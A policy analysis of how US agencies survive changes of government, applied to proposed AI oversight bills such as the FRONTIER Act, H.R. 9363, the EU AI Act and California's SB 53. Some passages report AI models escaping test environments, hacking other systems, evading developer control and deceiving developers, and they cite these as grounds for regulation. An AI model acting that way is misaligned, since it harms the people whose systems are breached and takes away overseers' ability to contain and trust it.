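The safeguards in the FRONTIER Act depend on an under secretary having a staff and wanting to use it, and an election can take away both. Political scientists have studied which American agencies outlast the politicians who created them, and their results at first seem contradictory.

### How long agencies last

Herbert Kaufman began this research in 1976 by comparing the agencies inside the US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. About 15 percent of the 1923 agencies, 27 of 175, had disappeared by 1973. This fitted the common belief that government agencies almost never disappear.

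Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that 251 of the 426 agencies the government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 percent, although the paper gives the figure as 62.

Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. He compared only the agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed in between. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 bodies that the US government created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. About 34 of them lasted no more than 12 years, so none could appear on either of Kaufman's lists. Kaufman admitted that his selection favored lasting agencies. He also left out bodies outside the executive departments, and those bodies may be less secure.

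About a third of one percent of Kaufman's agencies ended each year. Lewis's 426 agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years and 251 of them ended, or about 3.8 percent a year. At that rate, half of new agencies would be gone after 18 years.

Lewis counted an agency as ended if it closed along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. His figure therefore doesn't mean that the government stopped doing 59 percent of what it had started. In the 1950s, for example, the agriculture secretary closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had annoyed members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts, and gave its work to two other agencies.

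### Friends and enemies in power

Lewis also estimated how politics changes an agency's risk of ending in a given year. The risk was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power. The risk more than tripled if one party had created the agency while holding both and the other party later gained the same control.

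If the AI Safety Office has a 3 percent risk of being abolished each year under a friendly president, its chance of lasting eight years is 78 percent. If the yearly risk is 5 percent under an unfriendly president, that chance falls to 66 percent.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found in *After Enactment* that Congress often ends or restructures federal programs, and is most likely to do so when its party makeup differs substantially from that of the Congress that enacted them.

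Bodies can also close without a change of party. Democrats created the New Deal bodies, and Democratic presidents and Congresses closed 83 percent of those that ended, according to Boin and colleagues. Eight of the 63 bodies handed out emergency relief and lost their purpose as unemployment fell.

An agency's legal origin also matters for its survival. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) used most of Lewis's data to compare agencies by how they were created. The table shows its estimates as a yearly risk of termination, with agencies created by executive order set at 100.

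| How the agency began | Yearly risk of ending |
|---|---|
| Executive order | 100 |
| Order of a department | 68 |
| Reorganization plan | 43 |
| Statute | 35 |

The figure for departmental orders is the least certain. The advantage of a statute makes sense, because a president can cancel an order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. Some of that advantage may come from broad support, though, since Congress probably writes statutes for agencies that already have it. Boin and colleagues found that creation by law made no clear difference among the New Deal bodies after they allowed for other features. Only 25 of those bodies were created by law, so Lewis's larger sample deserves more weight.

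Carpenter and Lewis also asked at what age agencies are most at risk of being closed. In their model, politicians learn about an agency from rare events, such as a scandal or a failure, and the news is usually bad. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait for evidence to build up. The risk should therefore start low, rise and then fall. The data fit this pattern, but the peak came at about year 5 in one part of the analysis and year 12 in another.

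The AI Safety Office's eight-year expiry date falls between those two peaks, so Congress would vote on renewal at about the age when agencies are already most vulnerable. In this model, an agency that prevents disasters is at a particular disadvantage because politicians hear about its mistakes but not its successes.

Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the budget deficit was large, contrary to the usual assumption. They attribute this to the short-term cost of closing an agency, including severance pay and moving its work elsewhere. The effect weakened when they controlled for the number of new agencies each year, so this finding is less secure than their findings about politics.

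### Alive in law but unable to work

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise members on new technology. Its board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, which should have helped it survive a change of majority. Lewis counts the OTA as an agency that ended in 1995, but Congress has never repealed the law that created it.

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Republican leaders described this as a saving, but Carpenter and Lewis write that many Republicans resented the OTA for moving into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. Congress could reopen the office by funding it. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the office stayed closed.

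An agency can also keep its statute and its name while its leaders try to stop its work. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. Expecting opposition, the drafters let the president remove the director only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and they funded the bureau through the Federal Reserve so that hostile legislators couldn't cut its funding in the annual budget. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on removal in 2020 but upheld the funding arrangement in 2024.

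In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The new acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop nearly all work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. That summer Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. It did so in a budget law that the Senate could pass by a simple majority, so the usual 60-vote requirement did not protect the bureau.

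The bureau's employee union sued along with consumer groups, relying partly on tasks that the 2010 act says the bureau "shall" perform, such as handling consumer complaints. A federal judge blocked the mass dismissals. An appeals panel sided with the government in August 2025, but the full appeals court set that decision aside in December. The administration had meanwhile argued that the bureau couldn't lawfully draw money while the Federal Reserve was running at a loss. The judge rejected this argument, and in January 2026 Vought asked for money again.

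The bureau survived all of this by Lewis's definition. His method would also count an agency as surviving if it carried out no inspections for four years, so the survival figures probably understate how much a change of government can affect an agency.

The CFPB's drafters prepared for a hostile Congress, but their funding system depended on a director who wanted the money. Congress could avoid that weakness in an AI statute by making payments automatic. The bureau's mandatory duties protected it more than its funding did, because outsiders could enforce them. A duty to inspect every covered developer once a year would protect the AI Safety Office in the same way.

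### Protection from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Legislators have also tried to protect agencies by making their leaders hard to replace. In later work that Boin and colleagues summarize, Lewis found that agencies were less likely to end if they stood outside existing departments, had leaders with fixed terms, and limited how many appointees could come from one party. Among the New Deal bodies, however, those that were independent or led by a board were at greater risk than the others in their early years, and became safer only after about six years.

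Nearly all this evidence comes from years when Congress could legally protect commissioners from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that a president could remove members of the FTC only for causes Congress had listed. The Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss the officers who use it. In its view, agencies use that power when they write binding rules for private parties, decide cases against them or sue them in federal court. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may create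 independent agencies to help with its own functions but "may not foist those agencies upon the President" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*).

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, however, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's distinct history. An AI regulator has no comparable history to rely on. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the ruling narrow, since it rested on the administration's failure to let Lisa Cook argue her case.

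| Protection | What it was meant to do | Its value after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only for listed causes | Keep leaders in office when the president disagrees with them | Gone for the FTC, and probably for any body that enforces rules |
| Fixed terms | Spread appointments across several presidencies | A term sets the latest date a leader can leave, and the president can end it sooner |
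| Party balance | Keep the other party's members on the board | The president can dismiss those members and leave their seats empty |
| Money from outside the annual budget | Stop Congress from starving the agency | Still lawful, but a director may not ask for the money and Congress can lower the limit |
| A quorum or supermajority vote | Stop one party from acting alone | Apparently still available, but it can stop the agency from acting at all |

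The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes as possible responses to the ruling, but warns that they could slow or stop an agency's work. Suppose five members run the AI Safety Office, with no more than three from the president's party, and a new president dismisses the two from outside the party without nominating replacements. If the statute requires four votes for any decision, the remaining three can't repeal the safety tests, but they also can't update them or fine a developer, which suits a president who wants less regulation.

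Congress can reduce the damage by writing developers' duties into the statute, so that those duties continue while the board is short of members. A developer would still have to run the current tests and publish the results. State attorneys general could sue developers that didn't, as the FRONTIER Act would allow.

*Slaughter*, like *Chadha*, removed a safeguard but left in place the power it came with. Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters both suggested in *Slaughter* that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers without the protection from dismissal. Gorsuch noted that taking the powers back may now need enough votes to override a veto. An AI statute could avoid this by including a fallback. For example, if judges struck down the protection for the office's leaders, its power to block a model's release could pass to a court, which would act only at the office's request.

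The ruling left open whether a president may directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom an agency head appointed, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the Court's reasoning may also affect protections for ordinary civil servants. The engineers who test models for an AI oversight agency would be harder to recruit, and easier to pressure, if a president could dismiss them over a test result.

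Roberts's distinction would allow an AI body inside the legislative branch. It could test models with developers' consent and report to Congress, but it couldn't fine anyone. The president would have no say over its staff. The OTA had the same independence from the president, but a new majority in Congress closed it within a year of taking control.

### AI institutes without a founding statute

Several governments created AI testing bodies without passing a law. By the evidence on American agencies, these should be among the easiest to close.

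The Biden administration's Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In March 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million, a tenth of what Obernolte and Trahan's draft would give its successor each year. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month.

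The institute survived, but in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the mixture of security testing and industrial promotion described earlier. Under Lewis's definition, it would count as the same body because it stayed in the standards agency, even though its purpose had changed. A department has little reason to abolish a body if it can change that body's purpose with an announcement.

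Britain's Conservative government announced a taskforce with £100 million in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech.

Labour had also promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would establish the institute in law. By the end of 2025, ministers had not introduced a bill to do so. Until Parliament passes one, a minister can close or redirect the institute without Parliament voting on the change, and developers can legally refuse it access to their models.

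Germany took the same route in June 2026, when its government founded an AI institute by a cabinet-level decision. The institute is too new to show whether such bodies survive a change of government, and a later cabinet could reverse the decision in the same way.

The American and British bodies both outlived the governments that founded them, though neither had a statute. Two cases are too few to overturn the finding that a statute protects an agency, and Carpenter and Lewis's figures describe only a higher yearly risk, under which most agencies still survive any given year. Lewis's explanation of political turnover also assumes that the incoming party opposed the agency from the start. Labour had no quarrel with the British institute, and the Trump administration found a use for the American body's testers. Both bodies lasted by doing what the new governments wanted, which is fine if those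 governments' priorities are sound but doesn't protect work that a government dislikes.

### Whether a modest remit protects an agency

Developers have little reason to lobby against a body that only tests and advises, because it doesn't fine anyone or delay a release. Such a body can also supply technical findings to governments of either party. Both AI institutes fit this description. The CFPB, by contrast, had broad powers over a rich industry and faced campaigns against it for most of its existence.

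Few people may notice if a small agency disappears. No industry depended on the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and only the members of Congress it advised could save it. Many of its supporters lost power in a single election. Its budget was tiny by federal standards, which made it easy to cut for leaders who wanted to show that Congress was reducing its own spending.

Size alone doesn't seem to determine whether an agency survives. Lewis expected large agencies to be safer, but found no clear difference between those with their own line in the federal budget and those without one. Using agencies' actual budgets instead didn't change the result. Lewis's tables don't cover the scope of an agency's powers, which is closer to what a drafter wants to know.

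The example of the National Transportation Safety Board suggests that an agency with weak powers can last if it has firm duties. Because the board must investigate every civil aviation accident, any administration that stopped it would have to explain an uninvestigated crash. Airlines, pilots and passengers use its findings. A testing institute could be in a similar position if Congress required it to publish an evaluation of every frontier model before a federal agency bought access. Developers that wanted government contracts would then need the institute to stay open and fully staffed.

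Such a rule would also make the institute dependent on industry, as drug companies' fees have made the FDA. Developers would want fast evaluations more than thorough ones and would lobby for an institute that suited them. Federal buyers could balance that pressure if they relied on the results, because a careless test would directly harm the Defense Department or a public hospital.

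## Recent AI mandates tested against likely changes

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would replace the original text of a June 2026 House bill and establish in statute a federal AI testing center, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, inside NIST. The center's director would decide which "covered" AI systems to study. The director would have to publish a definition of these systems within 180 days, based on "characteristics and capabilities" that matter for national or economic security, and could update it at any time.

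The bill gives the center's director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", so the center could not make anyone cooperate. Developers could sign voluntary agreements to have their models tested, and no government could use the information they supplied to regulate the activity it concerned. The center would get $20 million a year, a fifth of the amount in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. It could pay up to 15 specialists as much as the vice president earns. The center would close after five years, but the bill authorizes funding through September 2032. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the authorization would outlast the center by nine months.

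### The other texts and their legal status

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would set a regulator's mandate. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on July 23. It was still pending there in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

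The text introduced in the House of Representatives sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
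| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an annual auditor, register, and report on the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

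The sponsors spent seven weeks revising their June draft and narrowed its override of state law, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Bullock had opposed the draft as written. In the release, he calls the new bill the best AI safety bill introduced in any jurisdiction, though he still sees flaws.

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier developers (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ trigger and applies its heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, builds on California's approach and adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them every year. Illinois's SB 315 adds the outside audits described earlier.

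The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The drafters had to add much of this late, and according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU scrambled in 2023 to make its draft cover generative models. The Act separately lists high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants.

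Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, but have not yet published a bill. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would let officials stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger". The table below omits the Act because the outline has no definitions to test.

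The table puts four texts through four likely changes.

| Text | Less compute produces a dangerous model | Harm comes from internal use or from many agents | A harm appears that no list names | The responsible official won't act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Fails: officials can only raise the trigger | Covers internal use by larger developers; unclear for harm spread over many incidents | Fails: only Congress can add to the list | Weak: much of the law waits for one official |
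| H.R. 9363 | Passes: the definition needn't mention compute | The center can study both, but only if developers agree | Passes for security dangers | Fails: nobody has a duty that others could enforce |
| EU AI Act | Passes: the Commission can lower the trigger or designate a single model | Covers harm from many agents; exempts most research before release | Mostly passes for general-purpose models | Weak: only the Commission can enforce the rules for these models |
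| California's SB 53 | Fails until the legislature acts | Covers internal use in part; unclear for harm spread over many incidents | Fails until the legislature acts | Fairly strong: duties apply directly, and an elected attorney general can sue |

H.R. 9363 adapts best to new technology but grants the least power to act on it. This makes sense, because legislators risk little by letting a director define "covered" systems when the definition imposes no obligations on developers. The FRONTIER Act's weak results are more surprising, since its drafters included update powers, review dates and an emergency power.

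### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary adjust the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only to "increase" them. The under secretary must review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. The thresholds are meant to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

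As algorithms improve, the trigger should usually be lower, but the under secretary has no power to reduce it. Between one review and the next, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 2.6-fold at Gundlach's rate and 100-fold at Epoch AI's.

Lawsuits, too, could only raise the trigger. A developer slightly above 10²⁶ operations could sue the under secretary for refusing to raise it, arguing that its models pose no catastrophic risk. A safety group that sued to lower it would lose, because a court can't order an official to use a power the statute doesn't grant.

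The sponsors' public reasons concern the size of the companies. Obernolte said in a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases that the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models" without undermining innovation. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said that it covers only a "handful of companies", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Those reasons support starting with a high trigger, but the rule that it can never be lowered is probably meant to assure smaller developers that no later administration can extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. That assurance has some value to people who distrust regulators, but the rule leaves the office unable to extend its oversight as a known danger becomes cheaper to reproduce.

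A one-way rule suits the dollar thresholds better, because inflation pushes more firms over a fixed figure every year and the figure has to be raised to correct for that. But falling development costs could still let a firm build a dangerous model while spending less than $1 billion.

The trigger has other weaknesses. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but has no rule for a small model trained on a larger model's outputs. If training the small model took only 4 × 10²⁵ operations, its developer could argue that it isn't a frontier model, however much it had learned from one. The definition also covers only models trained on broad data and "designed for generality". This improves on a bare compute figure because it exempts the weather-forecasting firm in the earlier example, but it would also exempt a specialized biology model that could help design a pathogen.

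The update clause mistakenly refers to the definitions by letter, such as "subsection (l) of section 2", when the bill numbers them. The twelfth letter matches the twelfth definition, so a judge would probably see what the drafters meant, but a developer's lawyers could still exploit this avoidable error.

A dangerous model below the trigger would fall outside the emergency power, which applies only to frontier models. Rep. Trahan's office says this power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict "a frontier model" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer above the trigger would therefore get a written finding, a hearing and a time limit, and officials couldn't use export controls against it on those grounds the way they did with Fable 5. A developer below the trigger would have none of these protections, so officials worried about its model would have to improvise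 again.

The two House bills could also work against each other. Suppose Congress passes both, and a developer invites the H.R. 9363 center to test a model above the trigger. The tests show the model helps users make a pathogen. The commerce secretary might want to base an emergency order on what the developer told the center, but H.R. 9363 forbids any government to use that information to regulate the activity. The ban is presumably meant to make developers willing to share information. Congress could add an exception for emergency orders and keep most of that benefit.

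The European approach to compute is more flexible. The Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold, and it can also designate individual models below it, using criteria such as a model's capabilities and number of users. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Congress could copy this power. An official could then add one model after a bad test result without bringing in every small developer, which would address much of the sponsors' worry.

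California was more cautious. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. This is close to the weaker kind of update that Mittelsteadt prefers, which depends on legislators finding time to act.

### Unreleased models

Developers use their strongest models internally before selling them, and some of the worst recent incidents have involved models that were still in testing. Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations cited a summer of "multi-agent AI incidents" and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control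 of unreleased models (ARI, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use much better than a law that applies only from the point of sale. Large developers must decide under their published frameworks whether to use a model internally, and send the under secretary a summary of the risks every three months. An IVO's assessment must also cover internal use. The emergency power extends to "development, deployment, or internal use", so the commerce secretary could stop a training run.

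*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, wants to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill's list of what a safety framework must contain includes protecting a model's weights from theft, but not keeping a model under test away from other people's computers. The list sets only the minimum content for the office's rules, which the office must review every year. The under secretary could therefore add this requirement without new legislation, but an amendment would make it certain.

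A more serious gap concerns laboratories that sell nothing. Suppose a company raises $5 billion from investors, spends all of it training models, and keeps the models for its own research. Its spending is far above the $1 billion threshold, but it would stay in the lowest tier because a developer must also pass the revenue threshold, and this one has no customers. It would owe no safety framework, audit or quarterly report. It would also never have to publish a report, because that duty starts when a developer makes a model available to someone else. It would have to report critical incidents, and the secretary could issue an emergency order, but officials would have little information to base one on. The bill doesn't define "gross revenues", so interest on the investors' money might count, which seems a poor way to decide whether a laboratory needs oversight. Congress could close the gap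 by making either threshold sufficient.

The two American texts also differ on what a developer must report. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of its four kinds of critical incident require no harm, and that the reporting deadline shrank from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. A model that escaped from a test and broke into a company without hurting anyone would count under the federal bill, but California's law would cover it only under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer. The commentary complains that officials would see a lot but could act only on very large events.

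Under the EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market. To protect scientific freedom and innovation, the Act exempts research, testing and development before then. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could dispute whether it applies to a test that was meant to stay in a laboratory but didn't. Once a model is on the market, its developer must consider risks from its development as well as its use. These rules are hardest to apply to a model that the developer never sells.

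### Many agents and a "single incident"

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by size and by route. The size is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in "a single incident involving a frontier model". The harm must also follow one of three routes:

- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available.
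- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or to what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition is nearly the same. The similarity is deliberate, since *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the June draft as raising the leading state laws to nationwide standards. Borrowing has the advantage that developers already know the terms, but it also copies California's gaps into a law that states couldn't easily correct.

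The words "single incident" fit one disaster better than many small harms. If AI agents built on three developers' models cooperated in a fraud that took $500 from each of 3 million people, the total would be $1.5 billion, and theft is on the list. A developer could answer that these were 3 million separate thefts, each far below the threshold, while a prosecutor would call the fraud one scheme. The text has no rule for choosing between these readings.

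The law can still apply when several developers' models cause the harm together, because each model only has to "materially contribute" to the damage, not cause all of it. But a developer might escape if its agents played a minor part, and each company's risk assessment could miss the danger because nobody would test the three companies' agents together. The under secretary could ask for such tests in the rules for safety frameworks, though an express duty to assess how a model behaves alongside other developers' agents would be firmer. Adding the phrase "a single incident or a series of related incidents" would settle the argument about the fraud.

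The EU's definition avoids the problem of counting harms. It defines a systemic risk as one that has a significant effect on the EU market, through a model's reach or its effects on such things as health, safety and fundamental rights, and that can spread "at scale across the value chain". This is vaguer than a numerical threshold, because a developer can check whether an accident injured 50 people, but nobody can say exactly when an effect becomes significant.

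### Harms outside the list

A new danger could be as large as those on the FRONTIER Act's list and still fall outside it. For example, thousands of AI agents trading with their owners' permission might all sell at once and set off a financial crash without stealing anything, attacking a computer or escaping anyone's control. The under secretary may write rules on frameworks, verifiers and thresholds but cannot add a route to the definition, so the office could do nothing about such a danger until Congress amended the definition.

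The bill also excludes "the loss of value of equity" from property damage, as California's law does. The drafters probably wanted to stop ordinary market movements from counting as catastrophes. A company worth $1 trillion loses $1 billion in market value if its shares fall by 0.1 percent, which can happen on any trading day, and a new AI product could easily reduce a competitor's value by that much.

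The exclusion is sensible for that purpose but produces strange results in a crash. "Property" includes intangible property, so bank balances and bonds seem to count while shares don't. If an AI system broke into trading firms' computers and caused $500 billion of losses, whether the event counted as a catastrophe could depend on what the victims owned. A narrower clause could exclude only losses that follow from competition or from news about a company. Removing the exclusion would still not cover the example of the agents that trade with permission, because that harm matches none of the three routes. Covering it would also require changing the list.

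The first route could also cover less as the technology spreads. It covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". If a free, downloadable model already gives dangerous advice on making a pathogen, the developer of a new model could claim that its own advice adds nothing to what the public can get. The drafters saw part of this problem, because a separate exclusion for public information doesn't count information that comes only from other foundation models. The weapons route lacks that wording and should include it, because otherwise each careless release would weaken the rule for the next developer.

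H.R. 9363 handles new dangers better. The center's director could redefine the covered systems after the first sign of a danger to markets, since the definition includes "economic security", and could evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system" in the meantime. The center would also report to Congress every year on new capabilities that AI systems have or might soon acquire. The center couldn't make anyone respond, but its reports would give Congress an official warning.

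The EU AI Act adapts to new risks differently for general-purpose models and high-risk uses. For general-purpose models, the open definition of systemic risk can cover a new harm without an amendment. For high-risk uses, the Commission can add new uses by delegated act, but only within eight areas set by legislators, including employment, education and law enforcement. Covering a dangerous use outside those areas requires a new law. This is partly for constitutional reasons, since EU legislators can delegate only "non-essential" changes, and adding a whole area would be hard to describe that way. The Commission must review the list of uses every year. It must also report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the areas need extending.

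### A commerce secretary who won't act

The FRONTIER Act creates its regulator in its definitions, where "Under Secretary" means the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The definitions set no term, qualifications or date for the appointment, and the Senate has no vote on it. The nine sections that Rep. Trahan's office summarizes include no budget for the regulator, and the bill's fees can pay only for the register of developers. H.R. 9363, though weak, gives the secretary three months to appoint a director and authorizes a fixed sum.

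A secretary who disliked the law could appoint someone who shared that view, or nobody. Large developers would still have to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors a year after enactment, whether or not any official had written a rule. But very large developers have to hire an IVO within a year of the under secretary first licensing one with room for clients, so that duty would never begin if the under secretary licensed none.

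Licensing could be late even under a willing official. The bill allows 180 days for three sets of rules and requires ordinary notice and comment for each. The review and comment steps that Mark and Scher counted can alone take longer than 180 days, and the bill sets no consequence for missing the deadline. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the reliance on licensed verifiers because it keeps the law flexible and technical standards out of the statute. Verifiers can change their methods faster than Congress can change a law, but this design also lets one official disable the bill's most demanding duty by failing to act.

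The state attorneys general may not be a reliable remedy. They could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day, but only after opting in "pursuant to the regulations promulgated by the Under Secretary". Under the bill, the under secretary "may" write those regulations but doesn't have to. An attorney general could argue that Congress didn't intend to let an official keep the states out by not writing them, and might win. Until a court agreed, enforcement would rest with the US attorney general, who serves the same president as the commerce secretary.

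The registration rule has the opposite effect, perhaps by accident. After a year, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a statement in the form that the under secretary prescribes. If nobody prescribes a form, every large developer is technically breaking the law, so the companies would have a reason to press for an appointment. The fine is only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that spends at least $1 billion in three years. This incentive would work better if the fine were larger and the drafters had created it deliberately.

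The emergency power is also optional. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary "may" then suspend the model. A first order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The secretary must consult the under secretary but can ignore the advice. Congress receives a copy of every order and a report twice a year on how the secretary has used the power. It receives no such document when the secretary decides not to issue an order, so members might never learn that an IVO had reported a risk. Requiring the secretary to explain each refusal to Congress within ten days would add little work and wouldn't force anyone to stop a model.

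An overeager secretary could misuse the same clause. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, a chance that exists today is "present", even if the disaster is years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would settle this without deferring to the department, but a model could be off the market for weeks before they did. The definition should require that the harm, not only the risk, be close.

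An unwilling agency could do less to weaken California's law, because the statute itself sets developers' duties and voters elect the attorney general who enforces them separately from the governor. However, nobody can tell developers what a good safety framework contains. New York's new office reports to a superintendent chosen by the governor, so its assessments could become gentler under a different governor, but the state's attorney general is also elected. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor even if no official takes an interest, although a lax auditor could provide little protection.

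The FRONTIER Act would displace much of this. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the bill bars states from imposing new duties on frontier developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, and this clause is aimed at all three state laws. The override covers the same subjects as the federal law, as its drafters intended, but states would lose those powers whether or not the under secretary ever licensed a verifier. Congress could let the state laws continue until the first federal rules take effect, and let state attorneys general sue without opting in.

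Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer propose to avoid the problem by making their federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stricter ones. That would keep the differing state rules that developers want a federal law to end. The sponsors are still asking experts to comment on the text.
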